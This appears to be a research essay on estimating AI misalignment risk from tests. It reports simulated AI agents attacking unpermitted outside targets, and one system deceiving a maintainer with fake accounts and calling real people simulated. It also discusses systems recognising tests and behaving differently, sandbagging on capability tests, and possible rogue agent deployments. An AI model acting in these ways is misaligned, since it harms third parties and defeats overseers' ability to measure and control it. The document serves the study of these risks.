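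Five other systems in the team's main comparison also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. This gap between what they said and what they did was smaller for some of them when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic system, was the exception and never continued the attack. It also wrote more often in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.

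Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight systems from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. Each scenario specified a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to break into it, which gave the system a reason to look for other targets.

| AI system | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
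|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 per cent | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 per cent | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1 per cent | Harmful or not permitted |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 per cent | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 | Harmful or not permitted |
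| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text. The two zeros also have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it could not see how to carry out an attack, and its more capable successors attacked in 7 and 32 per cent of runs. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or not permitted, which would be a better reason to expect good behaviour from a more capable version.

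The 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were three repetitions of each of 100 scenarios, and none produced an attack. If the runs were independent, this result would put the true attack rate below 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. But if the system always does the same thing in a given scenario, there were only 100 separate trials, and the upper limit is 3 per cent.

Neither limit applies to a different kind of scenario. Anthropic simulated one of its incidents, a hacking task that the system could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The last two had rates of 1 per cent or less in AISI's scenarios. Engineers know that a pump's failure rate depends on conditions such as steam and temperature, but nobody has a similar list of the conditions that make an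 AI system attack a third party.

### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is probably being tested, can bias a measured failure rate in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a system may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it realizes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Researchers looked for this recognition inside six AI systems in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They trained linear probes, which are simple weighted sums of a system's internal values, to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. For each system, the best probe scored above 0.7 on a measure called AUROC. Given one prompt of each kind, it would identify the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The systems therefore carry some information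 about whether they are being tested. But the probes might partly detect differences in style between the two sets of prompts, and their success does not prove that a system acts on the information.

Other researchers read the systems' written reasoning. Anthropic found that about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests showed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier system, considering whether it was being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with little supervision. Risk analysts most need to know what the system would really do in those scenarios.

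The answer also depends on how one measures awareness. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs, but when the team asked afterwards what the scenario was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified an alignment test. Anthropic's newer systems showed much more awareness while they worked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment.

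A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let a be the share of test runs that the system recognizes as tests, and suppose it never attacks in those. If r is its attack rate in all other runs, then

attack rate in tests = (1 − a) × r

| Invented system | Recognizes the test | Attack rate when it sees no test | Attack rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 per cent | 20 per cent | 19.6 per cent |
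| New, better at spotting tests | 95 per cent | 20 per cent | 1 per cent |
| New, better behaved | 2 per cent | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

The two new systems look equally safe in tests. In real use, if neither mistakes it for a test, one attacks 20 times as often as the other.

An analyst could try to correct for this by counting only the runs in which the system did not mention a test. For the system that is better at spotting tests, 300 runs would leave about 15 to count, with three attacks among them, which is consistent with any attack rate from about 4 to 48 per cent. The correction also fails if the system sometimes recognizes a test without mentioning it, or if the scenarios it recognizes are the ones where it would otherwise have been most likely to attack.

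GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent attack rate may instead be too high. In 89 per cent of its runs, the model correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might attack less often on a real network.

But a system's statement that nothing is real is a poor reason to ignore what it does. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. When AISI later asked whether the maintainer was real, 90 per cent of its answers cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the surroundings were artificial. Every clearly invalid argument the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue the attack. OpenAI has found signs that its systems thought they were in a simulation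 in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, although the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the system has said it is in a simulation.

### Copies and successors

One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four runs of the same exercise with Claude Opus 4.7. In all four, the system attacked the same real company, whose name resembled that of the fictional target. Copies of one AI system can make the same mistake whenever they face the same situation, whereas four human hackers might have made different ones. This is a common-cause failure, so having several copies back each other up may help very little.

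Repeated runs therefore provide less information than their number suggests. A thousand runs of one AI system are closer to a thousand tests of one valve than to one test each of a thousand valves. Repeated tests can give a precise failure rate for that valve, but the next valve may have a different flaw. Shared faults can also affect the measurements. AISI used Opus 5, one of the eight systems under test, to run the simulations and classify the results.

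AI systems also change much faster than reactors. Companies replace them within months, and a new system can make unsanctioned attacks more or less often than the one before it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made more of these attacks than its predecessors when UK AISI tested it before release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Among Anthropic's systems, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than Opus 4.8, but newer systems attacked much less often than Mythos 5.

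If developers knew what caused the differences, they could predict the next system's rate from the last one's. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident and found no single root cause, though adding more alignment training reduced such reasoning in a separate test. Anthropic had not seen signs of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting clues about whether it was real.

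### Component or opponent

Mythos 5 behaved strategically towards the maintainer, whom it tried to deceive with fake accounts. It is less clear whether it treated its testers as opponents. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, cooperation between copies, or attempts to hide the evidence. The systems pursued their assigned tasks recklessly. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm after Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which is some evidence that it behaved strategically towards its testers.

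A system may also behave well in tests without planning to. Training may have taught it to be careful when it meets certain cues, such as an implausible company name, without giving it any aim that it needs to hide. This doesn't change the risk estimate at first, because the rate of bad behaviour measured in the tests is too low in both cases, but it does change the remedy. If the cause is a habit, testers can remove the cues and get a better estimate. A strategic system would look for any cues that remained, and testers could not be sure that they had removed them all.

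Evaluators have started to ask about motives as well as failure rates. METR, an independent organization that assesses AI risks, studied the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. It would be hard to replace "plausibly" with a probability. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the systems to do well on those tests.

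### Assuming the worst about intent

An analyst can avoid estimating an AI system's intentions by assuming they are harmful and asking what the system could achieve. Regulators do the same when they specify the attacker that a nuclear plant's guards must be able to defeat. As with terrorism, the probability of a catastrophe is the chance that the system tries to cause one multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The first factor cannot exceed 1, so the probability of a catastrophe cannot exceed the second. If a system trying its hardest would succeed one time in 1,000, the risk is at most one in 1,000, even if every test of its intentions was misleading. In November 2024, UK AISI published a template for this type of "inability" argument, which a developer could use to show that a system lacks the skills for serious hacking.

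Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines this argument with several others. It first claims that Anthropic's systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to do serious harm unnoticed. It later claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the resulting harm. The claims mostly use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" where a reactor study would have numbers. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, its systems may be more capable than it thinks, or may more often be aware that they are being tested.

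In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the systems' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

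METR had also agreed with Anthropic in 2025, when it reviewed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be engaging in misaligned reasoning that the tests had missed, but considered this unlikely. Limited capabilities were one of its reasons then too.

An argument from inability weakens as systems improve. If a later system could succeed one time in five, the upper limit on the risk would rise from 0.1 to 20 per cent. The analyst would then need to estimate the first factor, the probability that the system tries, with no better way to do so than before. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back from attacking because of practical obstacles, so for them the two factors may rise together. A more skilful system faces fewer obstacles and therefore tries more often.

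The approach also gives no credit for good intentions. Consider two invented systems:

| System | Chance of success if it tries | Chance that it tries | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, badly trained | 2 per cent | 50 per cent | 1 per cent |
| More capable, well trained | 20 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

An analyst who assumes harmful intent will rank the first system as ten times safer, although its overall risk is 50 times higher. A developer that relied on this ranking would have little reason to invest in alignment training, since the training would never improve the result. However, the third column comes from the kind of test that a strategic system could pass even if it is unsafe.

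For lesser harms, an upper limit may be too high to be useful. Many AI systems could harass a stranger if they tried, so knowing that a system has this ability doesn't show how likely it is to use it. A developer who wants to prevent another July incident is better off counting how often systems harass people in varied and realistic tests. The count may be too low, but the developer can at least compare it with real use, where minor incidents are common enough to provide some data.

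The analyst also has to assume harmful intent when interpreting the capability tests. A system that meant harm could deliberately do badly on them, which is known as sandbagging, and the analyst would then set the upper limit too low. A poor result in a hacking test is more convincing if the system does equally poorly at similar work for paying customers, where it has less reason to hide its skill. If it writes excellent software for customers but fails at simple hacking, the analyst should doubt the test result.
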